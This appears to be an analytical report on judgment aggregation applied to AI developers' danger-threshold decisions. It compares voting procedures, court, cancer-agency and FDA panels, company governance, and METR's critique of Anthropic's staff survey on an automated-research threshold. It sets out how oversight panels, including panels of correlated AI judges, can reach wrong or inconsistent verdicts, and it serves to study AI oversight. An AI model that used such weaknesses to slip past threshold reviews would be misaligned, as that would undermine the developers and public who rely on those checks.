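Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compared the two procedures by their rates of false positives and false negatives, and added a third rule that lies roughly halfway between them. *Optimal decision rules for the discursive dilemma* (2023) searches for the rule that minimises a weighted combination of the two errors on an AND conclusion, rather than comparing a fixed set of rules. This seems the right approach for a danger threshold. It requires a developer to say how bad each error is, but choosing a voting procedure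 without doing so makes the same judgment implicitly.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

So far a verdict has counted as right if it matched the facts about the threshold, even if the panel was wrong about the premises. Suppose P is true and Q is false. A panel that votes on the premises might reject P and accept Q. It would be wrong about both premises but still correctly conclude "not crossed".

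Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, showed that premise-based voting is always better if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. If any right answer will do, premise-based voting is still usually better, but conclusion-based voting sometimes does better. Their shorter version uses the example of a university department deciding whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. Conclusion-based voting tends to do better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, and few candidates meet both standards. A voter can misjudge a candidate's teaching or research and still correctly reject someone who falls short, but must judge both correctly to accept someone who qualifies. Conclusion-based voting therefore benefits from errors when most candidates fall short.

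On the five-member panel, with only P true, the two aims give opposite rankings:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly finds "not crossed" | 86% | 93% |
| Does so for the right reasons | 70% | 48% |

For conclusion-based voting, "the right reasons" means that a majority of members each accept P and reject Q. If the developer counts every wrong verdict equally and does not care about the reasons behind a verdict, premise-based voting makes fewer errors on this panel only when each premise has more than a 43 per cent chance of being true. For many models that come before a threshold panel, the chance would be lower than that.

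Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, rightly objected that part of this comparison was unfair. Bovens and Rabinowicz counted conclusion-based voting as right for the right reasons only when more than half the members held exactly the correct pair of opinions. When no pair had a majority, they scored the result as a failure, although the procedure had given no answer. Hartmann and Sprenger replaced it with a rule that always gives an answer, by adopting the complete set of opinions with the most supporters. They proved that under reasonable conditions premise-based voting still judges the whole situation correctly more often than any rival. For the five-member panel, the most popular set of opinions is correct about 65 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for premise-based voting.

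Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the reasons for a decision sometimes don't matter. A city council that rightly refuses to build a harbour has avoided a mistake even if it misjudged why the harbour was a bad idea. But they point out that someone can contest a correct decision that rests on bad grounds, as when an employer turns down an unsuitable job applicant for a reason that is false.

A threshold panel has a further reason to get the premises right, because a slightly stronger model will soon follow. If the current model already gives meaningful help but a novice would still fail in the laboratory, the developer should watch for anything that makes novices more likely to succeed. If the panel reversed these two findings, its verdict would do no harm for the current model, but it would mislead the developer about the next one by telling them to watch for an improvement over the tools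 of 2021, which has already happened.

### Members who want the panel to be right

These calculations assume that members vote as if deciding alone. A member who wants the panel's verdict to be right should reason differently, because one member's vote changes the verdict only when the other members are tied.

When the five-member panel votes on the conclusion of an AND threshold, and each premise had a 50 per cent chance beforehand, a member who accepts only P thinks there is a 21 per cent chance that the model has crossed, and would naturally vote "not crossed". That vote matters only if the other four split 2 to 2. Such a split is much more common when the model has crossed than when it hasn't, so it raises the chance to 43 per cent. If a missed crossing is at least 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, this member does best to vote "crossed" despite believing that the model probably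 hasn't crossed. Conclusion-based voting removes the incentive to misreport for members who want the verdict to match their own opinion, but not for members who want it to match the facts.

Two papers study members who share this aim. In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) looked for the rules that use everything such members know. They found that a separate quota for each issue is the right choice in only some cases. In *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, De Clippel and Eliaz (2015) compared the two procedures for strategic voters.

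Strategic voting can make conclusion-based voting reliable on a large panel. Suppose members who accept exactly one premise vote "crossed" a fifth of the time. If members judge each premise with 70 per cent accuracy, the expected share of "crossed" votes is 57 per cent when both premises are true, 33 per cent when one is, and 17 per cent when neither is. A large enough panel would then almost always reach the correct verdict, whereas honest voting would leave it just short of a majority whenever the threshold had been crossed. A five-member panel gains less. It detects 64 per cent of crossings and gives false alarms in 20 per cent of cases with one true premise, both worse than under premise-based voting. Members would also have to agree on how often to vote against their own opinion, which seems a lot to ask.

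### Panels of AI advisers and shared errors

A developer could also put the questions to several AI models, or to one model several times. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, considered how such a panel looks to someone who sees the votes but doesn't know the answer. They call a panel visibly split when at least two advisers take each side. Adding independent, competent advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes a visible split more likely. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 94 per cent of cases (ties broken by a coin toss) and the panel is visibly split in 95 per cent. A large enough panel is more likely to be visibly split than its majority is to be right if each adviser's accuracy is below 80 per cent, but this never happens at 80 per cent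 or above.

The paper deals with single questions, but its formula can be applied to each premise separately. Five members with 70 per cent accuracy split 3 to 2 on a given premise 44 per cent of the time, and on at least one of two premises 69 per cent of the time. An executive who took such splits as a sign of a bad panel would misjudge this one more often than not. The margin is still informative. If a premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true before the vote, that chance rises to 99 per cent after a 5 to 0 vote in favour and 93 per cent after 4 to 1, but only to 70 per cent after 3 to 2, the same as after a single member's yes.

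All of these figures assume that members make mistakes independently, which is unlikely on threshold panels because members read the same test results, often written by the same team. If all five members always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no more accurate than a single member. Both procedures would then detect 49 per cent of crossed AND thresholds and give false alarms in 21 per cent of cases with one true premise. Dietrich and List show that shared causes of error like these usually limit accuracy, however many members a panel has. If one set of tests in ten misleads everybody about Q, for instance because the tests have become too easy, even a very large panel will be wrong about Q a tenth of the time.

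A different kind of dependence makes the choice of procedure matter less. List points out that the two procedures always agree if members who are right about P are always right about Q too.

AI advisers may share errors even more than people do. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models, used as judges, supplied only about two independent votes. In their own simulation of fourteen advisers, each 70 per cent accurate, a moderate correlation (0.5) raised the chance of a unanimous wrong answer from one in twenty million to one in 66. Such a panel would look most trustworthy when it was unanimous, including when it was unanimously wrong. Neither voting procedure could correct that error, because the advisers would all vote the same way on the premises and on the conclusion.

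## How courts, cancer reviewers and medical regulators vote

Groups outside the AI industry have for decades combined several expert findings into one verdict, and some publish enough for outsiders to recount the votes. The US Supreme Court votes on who wins the case. The World Health Organization's cancer agency settles the separate findings first, then looks up the verdict in a table. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration vote on both the findings and the verdict.

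### Two justices who voted against their own reasoning

The Supreme Court decides a case by counting the justices' votes on the outcome rather than on each legal issue, which is conclusion-based voting. The justices discuss the issues in signed opinions, so anyone can count the votes on each issue afterwards.

*Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989) turned on whether a company could sue the state of Pennsylvania in federal court for the cost of cleaning up pollution. The suit could go ahead only if a federal environmental law allowed it and the Constitution allowed Congress to pass such a law. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, sets out where each justice stood:

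| Justices | The law allows the suit | The Constitution allows such a law | Suit goes ahead, on own analysis | Vote cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy | No | No | No | No |
| Court | Yes, 5 to 4 | Yes, 5 to 4 | No, 4 to 5 | Yes, 5 to 4 |

Pennsylvania would have won if every justice had voted according to their own analysis. It lost because White deferred to the majority on one of the two issues. He argued for six pages that the environmental law did not allow the suit, but a majority thought it did, and he wrote "I accept that judgment". He then voted on the constitutional issue alone. Scalia was also in the minority on one issue and the majority on the other, but he did not defer, and he dissented.

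In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co*, O'Connor's view of the Constitution had no majority, so she deferred on that issue and went on to consider the environmental law. She was in the minority there too, but this time she kept to her own view and voted against the suit. If all nine justices had deferred on every issue they lost, the vote would have been 9 to 0 and the Court would in effect have been voting on the premises. Because each justice was free to choose whether to defer, White's choice decided the case.

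The five justices in the majority on the constitutional issue did not all rely on the same reasons. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, White agreed with the other four that Congress had the power but disagreed with their reasoning. Seven years later, *Seminole Tribe of Fla. v. Florida* (1996) overruled the decision. The summary of that case describes the earlier ruling on Congress's power as a plurality opinion, meaning that less than a majority of the justices had joined it.

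By then it had happened again, in a case with three issues, the Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). A man convicted of murder had confessed to a fellow prisoner, a paid government informant who offered him protection from other inmates in return. Arizona's highest court had ordered a new trial. The test for that order was a mixed rule, with an OR inside an AND: the informant must have coerced the confession, and either courts can never excuse the use of a coerced confession as harmless or its use in this trial was not harmless.

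| Justices | Confession coerced | Such an error can be harmless | This error was harmless | New trial, on own analysis | Vote cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No answer | No | No |
| Court | Yes, 5 to 4 | Yes, 5 to 4 | No, 3 to 5 | No, 4 to 5 | Yes, 5 to 4 |

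This time Kennedy switched. He thought the confession was not coerced, but accepted the majority's finding that it was, to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a death-penalty case. Without that switch, the Court would have cancelled the new trial even though majorities of the justices held that the confession was coerced and that using it had not been harmless.

Kennedy and Souter also differed on whether to answer a question whose premise they both rejected. Both thought there was no coercion, and therefore no error to call harmless or harmful. Kennedy assumed the majority was right about coercion and answered, while Souter did not answer. A panel member who denies that AI progress has doubled has the same two options when asked what caused "this doubling".

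### What legal scholars made of the switches

Rogers found about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice might have changed the result by deferring on an issue, and no justice did so in any of them. Justices had voted against their own analysis in six cases before *Union Gas*. In five, the Court was split between three possible orders and could not have issued a judgment unless a justice gave way. In the sixth, *United States v. Vuitch* (1971), two justices who thought the Court had no power to hear the appeal helped decide it anyway.

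Rogers concludes that justices should not vote against their own stated analysis, because doing so makes the law less predictable. A justice who does so could appeal to precedent, since judges often follow earlier rulings they disagree with. Rogers replies that precedent matters because people rely on it and because courts should treat like cases alike. Nobody can have relied on a ruling that the Court is still making, and there is no earlier case to be consistent with.

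Rogers also admits that voting on outcomes can produce a strange run of decisions. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), the Court could overturn a labour agency's order only if the agency had made an earlier rule improperly and that mistake invalidated the order. Six justices accepted the first claim and five the second, but only two accepted both, so the Court upheld the order by 7 to 2. Rogers then imagines two similar cases, each with one of the claims no longer in dispute. The Court would overturn the order in both, by 5 to 4 and 6 to 3, and no justice would think it had decided all three cases correctly. A threshold panel that reviews one AI model after another could produce a similar run of decisions, and a developer would struggle to work out from them what its next model had to avoid.

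*The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (Cohen, 2010) reports that scholars had found roughly twenty conflicts between issues and outcome in the Court's whole history. That suggests they are rare, though a conflict is visible only when enough justices state a view on every issue. One example is the OR case *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. The law was invalid if it broke either of two clauses of the Constitution. Four justices thought it broke the clause on taking private property, and a fifth thought it broke the clause on due process. By Cohen's count, the Court rejected the first objection by 5 to 4 and the second by 8 to 1, although four of the eight only hinted strongly at their view on due process. The Court still struck the law down by 5 to 4, with no justice deferring to the majority's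 view on either objection.

The Court reached the premise-based result in *Union Gas* and *Fulminante* and the conclusion-based result in *Eastern Enterprises*, but never adopted a rule for choosing between them. Under Kornhauser and Sager's metavote, all nine justices would at least have had to vote on which method to use.

Some scholars want the Court to vote issue by issue. Cohen argues that this would not remove the conflicts, because a single issue can contain two more: whether an earlier ruling covers the case, and whether the Court should keep that ruling. A party that needs the earlier ruling to win could have a majority on both points and still lose. Cohen lists eleven such cases and advises lawyers to ask the Court more often to overturn a precedent, since persuading even one justice may change who wins. A chair who splits a threshold into more premises could change the verdict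 in much the same way. *More votes, more irrationality* (2019) also defends voting on the outcome, against what its abstract calls a significant body of scholarly work.

### A fixed table for cancer hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) decides whether chemicals, jobs, infections and other exposures can cause cancer in people. Under the rules in the preamble to its reviews (IARC, 2019), it considers three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an exposure affects cells and whether it behaves like known carcinogens.

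A working group of outside scientists meets for about eight days. Specialists in each kind of evidence first propose a grade for it. Human and animal evidence can each be "sufficient", "limited", "inadequate" or "suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", while mechanistic evidence can be "strong", "limited" or "inadequate". The whole group then reviews the grades, changes them if necessary and adopts them. Finally, the chair proposes an overall class, using a table that IARC fixed in advance. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

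| Overall class | Grades that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence together with strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people |
| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | At least two of these: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must come from people or from human cells or tissues |
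| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| Group 3: not classifiable | Most other combinations |

This is close to premise-based voting, because the group decides the grades and the overall class follows from them. The rule for Group 1 has the same form as Anthropic's "S or (D and A)". The grades for human evidence include a standard of certainty. "Sufficient" means the group has ruled out chance, bias and other explanations with reasonable confidence, while "limited" means a causal link is credible but the group could not rule out those other explanations. IARC gives "established" and "not ruled out" separate labels, a distinction that Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes blurred.

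If IARC simply counted votes on each kind of evidence, the table could give a different group from the one most members would choose. Suppose one scientist finds limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence, a second finds limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, and a third finds none of the three. The first two would each choose Group 2A. But only the finding of limited human evidence has a majority, so the table gives Group 2B.

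IARC has three ways to soften such a conflict. It aims for consensus, which it defines as broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement, and the chair may poll the members when consensus isn't apparent. If scientists still interpret the evidence very differently, the published review may describe the alternative views and roughly how much support each had. The group may also "exceptionally" put a substance in a different class from the one the table gives, as long as it explains why. This third option matters most because it lets scientists who agree on a conclusion avoid a verdict they all reject. Having to explain should discourage them from using it whenever they dislike a result, though IARC doesn't define "exceptionally".

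The table also includes a premise that lowers the class. Sufficient animal evidence normally puts a substance in Group 2B even if the human evidence is inadequate. If the reviewers also find strong evidence that the mechanism causing the animal tumours doesn't operate in humans, the substance moves to Group 3. None of the AI thresholds from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has a premise like this, but one could be a finding that a model succeeded in a test only because the test environment contained the answers.

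IARC still uses these rules and reprints them in volume 135. Even without the override, some of their wording leaves room for judgment, because sufficient animal evidence with strong evidence from exposed people "may" lead to Group 1, and two of the three findings "generally" lead to Group 2A.

### Safe, effective, but worth the risk?

When a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a heart or blood-vessel device, the agency can consult a panel of outside experts. According to Medtech Insight, the panel votes on three questions: whether the evidence shows that the device is safe, whether it shows that the device is effective, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

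On 23 August 2023 the panel considered Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral, a catheter system that treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves around the arteries of the kidneys. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) gives the votes:

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there reasonable assurance that it is safe? | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there reasonable assurance that it is effective? | 7 | 6 | 0 |
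| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The panel found the device safe and effective, but its third vote, on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, was tied at 6 to 6. The chair, who votes only to break a tie, voted no.

The doctrinal paradox can't explain this result, although it looks similar. If "worth the risks" meant "safe and effective", the third vote would have been 7 to 6 like the second, because everyone agreed on safety. At least one member must have voted that the device was both safe and effective and then declined to vote that it was worth the risks. Those positions are consistent, because a treatment can work and do little harm, yet help so little that even a small risk is too much.

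The panel's discussion supports this reading. Members thought the device lowered blood pressure by less than a single drug does, and weren't sure how long the effect would last or how large it would be outside the trials. One of the two main trials had missed its target. Members also had to vote on the device's use in the patients Medtronic proposed to treat, and they thought the trials had enrolled a different population. So a member could think the device helped some people with milder disease and still vote no because of the proposed label.

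A threshold panel could borrow the practice of asking for the overall verdict separately, which shows whether members think the premises cover everything that matters. If a panel unanimously accepted both halves of an AND threshold but split on "crossed", the developer would know that the written premises had left something out.

The FDA makes the final decision. It considers the panel's recommendations in its own review, according to Vascular News' *FDA panel split on risk and benefit of Symplicity Spyral renal denervation*. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic hypertension device faces new challenges after FDA advisory panel vote* reported that the vote did not necessarily mean a refusal, and that a rival device from ReCor had won its vote on benefits and risks by 10 to 2. The FDA approved Medtronic's device that November. Since the panel only advises, its three answers don't have to be consistent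 with each other, and the agency can use what it finds helpful in each.

### Which procedure people choose

People outside courts and agencies have no settled preference between voting on each criterion and voting on the overall verdict, and what they prefer depends partly on what the verdict is. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions*, had 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new job, which required someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both. The participants saw all the answers and said which way they would rather have the administrators vote.

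Bonnefon varied two things. The job was either one that everybody wanted or one that nobody wanted, and for half the participants "trilingual" became "strong experience in team management", which young people seldom have. The table shows how many preferred to vote on each criterion, the method that would move the employee:

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Job everybody wants | 50% | 52% |
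| Job nobody wants | 35% | 42% |

People tended to favour whichever method gave the employee the better result. More of them chose the separate votes when the result was a promotion than when it was a demotion, although the administrators' opinions were the same. The second effect was weaker. People seemed slightly more willing to accept someone who met each criterion according to a different majority when the two criteria rarely go together.

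Simplicity was linked to preference much more strongly than either of these. Most participants found a single vote on the profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. This link is harder to interpret because Bonnefon asked people to rate simplicity rather than varying it, and liking a method may make it seem simpler. The description also always presented the single vote first, which could have favoured it.

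Bonnefon later ran two experiments in which the same people saw both positive and negative versions of a problem. Changing the description could reverse which procedure a person preferred, with large swings in the collective verdict they endorsed. The participants were volunteers reading short stories, and experts on a real panel might be more consistent. Still, the results give developers another reason to choose the procedure before anyone has seen the votes. Leniency could push a threshold panel either way, since finding "not crossed" favors the developer, while finding "crossed" may be better for everyone else.

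### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

We can recount the votes in *Fulminante* because the justices signed their opinions. The FDA published its panel's totals and a summary of the discussion within a day, and makes transcripts available. IARC publishes the reasons for each classification but keeps its drafts private, arguing that they would mislead readers about the consensus. Its reviews still reveal more about disagreement than OpenAI's announcements about Astra, which named no dissenters and gave no count for either half of the threshold.

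The evidence also differs. IARC generally considers only studies that anyone can read. A company may submit unpublished research on a pesticide or a drug only if it makes enough of the work public for outsiders to check its quality and look for selective reporting. AI developers, by contrast, run many of their most important tests in private, on models that nobody else has.

IARC has also had several decades to refine its categories, whereas Anthropic revised its definition of a single threshold twice in about four months. IARC announces a review about a year before the meeting and aims to publish the full volume about nine months afterward. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first finding on the model. A chemical stays the same during a review, but a developer could replace an AI model before a panel working at IARC's speed delivered its verdict.

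The verdicts have different consequences too. IARC judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, leaves the size of the risk to others and recommends no regulations. It can therefore put a substance in Group 3, which it stresses is not a finding of safety, and wait for better studies. A developer with a model ready for release has to act as if the model either has or hasn't crossed the threshold, even if the panel can't decide.

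Independence from the maker may be the largest difference. Medtronic proposed how doctors should use its device but had no vote on whether the device worked. IARC checks its scientists' financial interests, publishes a summary of them about two months before the meeting and forbids lobbying. Experts with a serious conflict of interest may share what they know, but they can't help write about the cancer data or take part in the verdict. Under these rules, the company leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could advise on an OpenAI model but would not be allowed to judge it.

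## Who decides at AI companies, and what a staff survey showed

Unlike courts and medical panels, AI companies mostly publish only who is responsible for a verdict, and sometimes not even that. The closest thing to a published vote on a danger threshold is a survey that Anthropic gave to 16 employees in early 2026. The evaluator METR later examined the survey in detail.

### Advisers, deciders and boards

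OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges how capable each new model is and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes "any final decisions" the group needs. Leadership can act without the group, so the advisers can't block a decision by failing to reach a view. The board oversees this process through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse a decision.

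The framework is less clear about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the section on testing, the advisers can "determine" that it has, but in the appendix on decision-making, they assess and recommend, and leadership makes "all final decisions". If the advisers found a crossing and the chief executive disagreed, each side could quote the framework in its favour.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, including the company's view on whether it has crossed each threshold. Other staff, and usually outsiders, comment on the draft. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the current policy, these two people decide whether Anthropic has assessed the risk adequately and how to proceed with development and release. They approve the report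 as a whole and do not vote separately on whether a threshold has been crossed.

They must then send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the *marginal risk* argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

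Google's framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, doesn't name who decides. In three sentences on governance, Google says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a question, but it doesn't say who would receive that question. Google listed this description among the improvements in the April 2026 version. Elsewhere, the framework allows an unspecified "appropriate governance function" to approve a small, low-risk release outside the company even if the model has reached a threshold.

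| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, other staff, usually outsiders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and RSO | Not named |
| Role of the board | Can reverse decisions | Receives them, and must approve if marginal risk is central | Not stated |
| If advisers disagree | Their chair decides | No rule | Unspecified escalation |
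| Voting rule for thresholds | None | None | None |

### When the deciders disagree

OpenAI can do without a voting rule because one person makes the final decision at each stage, first the chair and then the chief executive. Anthropic has two deciders and no rule for breaking a tie. The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so could probably settle what "this doubling" means in the threshold for automated research. That authority wouldn't extend to a disagreement about whether progress had in fact doubled.

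If the chief executive and the RSO must both approve a risk report, either can block it. But blocking a report that says "not crossed" leaves open whether the threshold has been crossed, and the policy has no default verdict for that case. The two could also agree on the verdict for entirely different reasons. Suppose the chief executive thinks that Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff but not that automation has doubled the rate of progress, and the RSO thinks the reverse. Both would say "crossed", each for a reason the other doesn't accept.

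Anthropic does have something like a voting rule for a related question. A risk report on a model past the automated research threshold needs an outside review if it is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't judge the company's conclusions. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Trust thinks it is.

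This rule can't produce a contradiction, because the four parties judge the whole description and don't vote on its parts. (Two of the four are groups, and the policy doesn't specify how either reaches its opinion.) But the rule covers only one of two conditions that must both be met. The other is that the model has crossed the threshold, which depends on what Anthropic concludes. If the company places a model below the threshold, a board that finds the public report uninformative can't use this clause to demand a review. In April 2026, however, Anthropic gave the Trust a separate power to request an outside review of any risk report.

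### What one decider gains and loses

A chief executive who decides alone is a dictator in the theorems' sense, since the company's verdict matches that person's opinion however the advisers vote. In return, the company's verdicts are consistent as long as the executive obeys the connection rule. This holds even on Anthropic's mixed threshold, where a panel that decides each question by its own votes has no such guarantee. Nobody can change the verdict by splitting a premise in two or reordering the questions, because every faithful ballot gives the same result when there is a single consistent voter. Consistency is no longer guaranteed if the executive votes by a probability cutoff.

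It also fails if different people decide different questions. Suppose OpenAI's advisers record that a model gives novices meaningful help (P) and that a novice could create a known threat (Q), but the chief executive doubts Q and concludes that the model has not crossed the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's files then contain P, Q and "not crossed". Majority voting can produce the same contradiction, but here no vote was close, and there may not have been a vote. The chief executive could prevent this by stating which premise they reject.

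The main drawback of a lone decider is lower accuracy. If each person is right about each of two premises 70 per cent of the time, a lone decider detects 49 per cent of crossed AND thresholds, while five independent members who vote on each premise detect 70 per cent.

A chief executive with good advisers can do as well as the panel, but only if the advisers pass on enough information. If the chief executive sees all five votes on P and all five on Q, they can apply the connection rule themselves. A bare recommendation, or a chair's report that the group "accepts P and Q", gives them much less information. It doesn't show whether the vote for each premise was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2, and a 5 to 0 vote is far stronger evidence. OpenAI requires the advisers to give leadership a rationale as well as a recommendation, which helps, but it doesn't require them to report how the vote split.

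Annual appointments may also make the advisers less independent, because a member who wants the chief executive to reappoint them has a reason not to be the only one who finds that a model has crossed the threshold. Still, there are good reasons to have one person in charge. Someone has to answer for a release, and some risks develop too quickly for OpenAI's normal process, so it has a fast track for them. Those reasons apply more to choosing safeguards than to deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, because being accountable for that finding doesn't make it correct.

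### Reasons on the record, but not dissents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties. It covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not New York's law on advanced models. For each model in the framework's scope, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and in what foreseeable circumstances that justification might no longer hold. It draws on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts to write the justification. OpenAI also writes a risk assessment report for each model and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere when the model launches.

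These duties concern reasons, but by OpenAI's account, neither set of rules requires a company to record how its advisers voted, whether anyone dissented, or why. A group that split 4 to 3 could submit a single agreed justification and meet every duty OpenAI describes.

Listing the circumstances that would undermine a verdict gives readers some of the information that a vote on premises would. If OpenAI wrote that a model's risk was acceptable because novices still failed in the laboratory, and that a study showing otherwise would change this, readers would know that the verdict depended on rejecting Q, which they couldn't tell from the verdict alone.

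The EU rules add another group who might disagree, because the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for EU purposes, alongside the advisers, the chief executive and the main board. OpenAI's document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides about releases, but the relevant appendix has no voting rule.

Employees who disagree have other ways to be heard inside the company. At OpenAI, they can request a summary of the test results and of the advisers' recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and anyone can raise a concern about a possible breach of the framework. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It accepts anonymous reports of breaches and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising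 safety concerns. Its chief executive and RSO must pass internal comments on to the board and the Trust. But outsiders don't learn from any of this how many people dissented, whereas IARC's cancer reviews sometimes report the number.

### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold, which was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests were no longer hard enough to settle this. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

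The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements in tooling and in *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people gave that answer and five did not. Anthropic then messaged the five directly and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them eventually put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

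Anthropic's risk report nevertheless said that "None of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate. A correct summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR also pointed out that the report left out the word "modest", which made the survey seem to rule out more than it did. METR removed both objections when it updated its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

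METR's more serious criticism was that the answers were too coarse. An employee who saw a 1 per cent chance and one who saw a 49 per cent chance had to give the same answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely", although nobody could have ruled the capability out. The question was suited to finding out whether the model had probably crossed the threshold, but Anthropic used the results to rule out a crossing. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

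The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that crossing the threshold would have called for, and its first sentence described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table containing the crucial question described it as about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated both this possible bias and the small sample as minor problems.

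METR considered the respondents' doubtful accuracy a significant problem. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects well. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most that model might achieve with better tools.

### Recounting the survey under other rules

The survey worked as a vote on the conclusion alone. If we count the five other answers as votes for "crossed", which is generous because the question looked three months ahead, different voting rules give these results:

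| Rule | First answers (11 "unlikely", 5 other) | After follow-up (15 "unlikely", 1 unclear) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| "Not crossed" needs more than two-thirds | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| "Not crossed" needs three-quarters | Undecided | Not crossed |
| One vote for "crossed" is enough | Crossed | Not crossed |
| "Not crossed" needs every member's vote | Not established | Not established |

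Majority voting gives the same verdict before and after the follow-up. Under a cautious rule, where a single "yes" triggers stricter safeguards, the first answers would have triggered them, but no clear "yes" remained after the follow-up. The last two rows differ only in how they treat the person who never answered directly. The model is below the threshold if silence can't block a finding of "not crossed", but Anthropic was still one vote short if everyone has to say "not crossed".

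The follow-up also changes how confident we should be in the count's result. Suppose each respondent judges the question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the odds were even beforehand. "Not crossed" led by six among the first answers, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the model had the capability. It led by fifteen among the later answers, which leaves 0.2 per cent. With a 5 per cent cutoff, only the second count would have ruled out a crossing. If respondents are right 70 per cent of the time, even the first count leaves only 0.6 per cent. Colleagues who use the same model in the same offices probably share many of their errors, so all of these estimates of the chance of a crossing are too low.

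Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk. Someone who misread the question should be able to correct their answer, just as a panel member who misunderstood a motion should be able to vote again. But some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, in a way that made their answers imply lower risk. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Asking all 16 again would have avoided doubt about whether the follow-up was fair.

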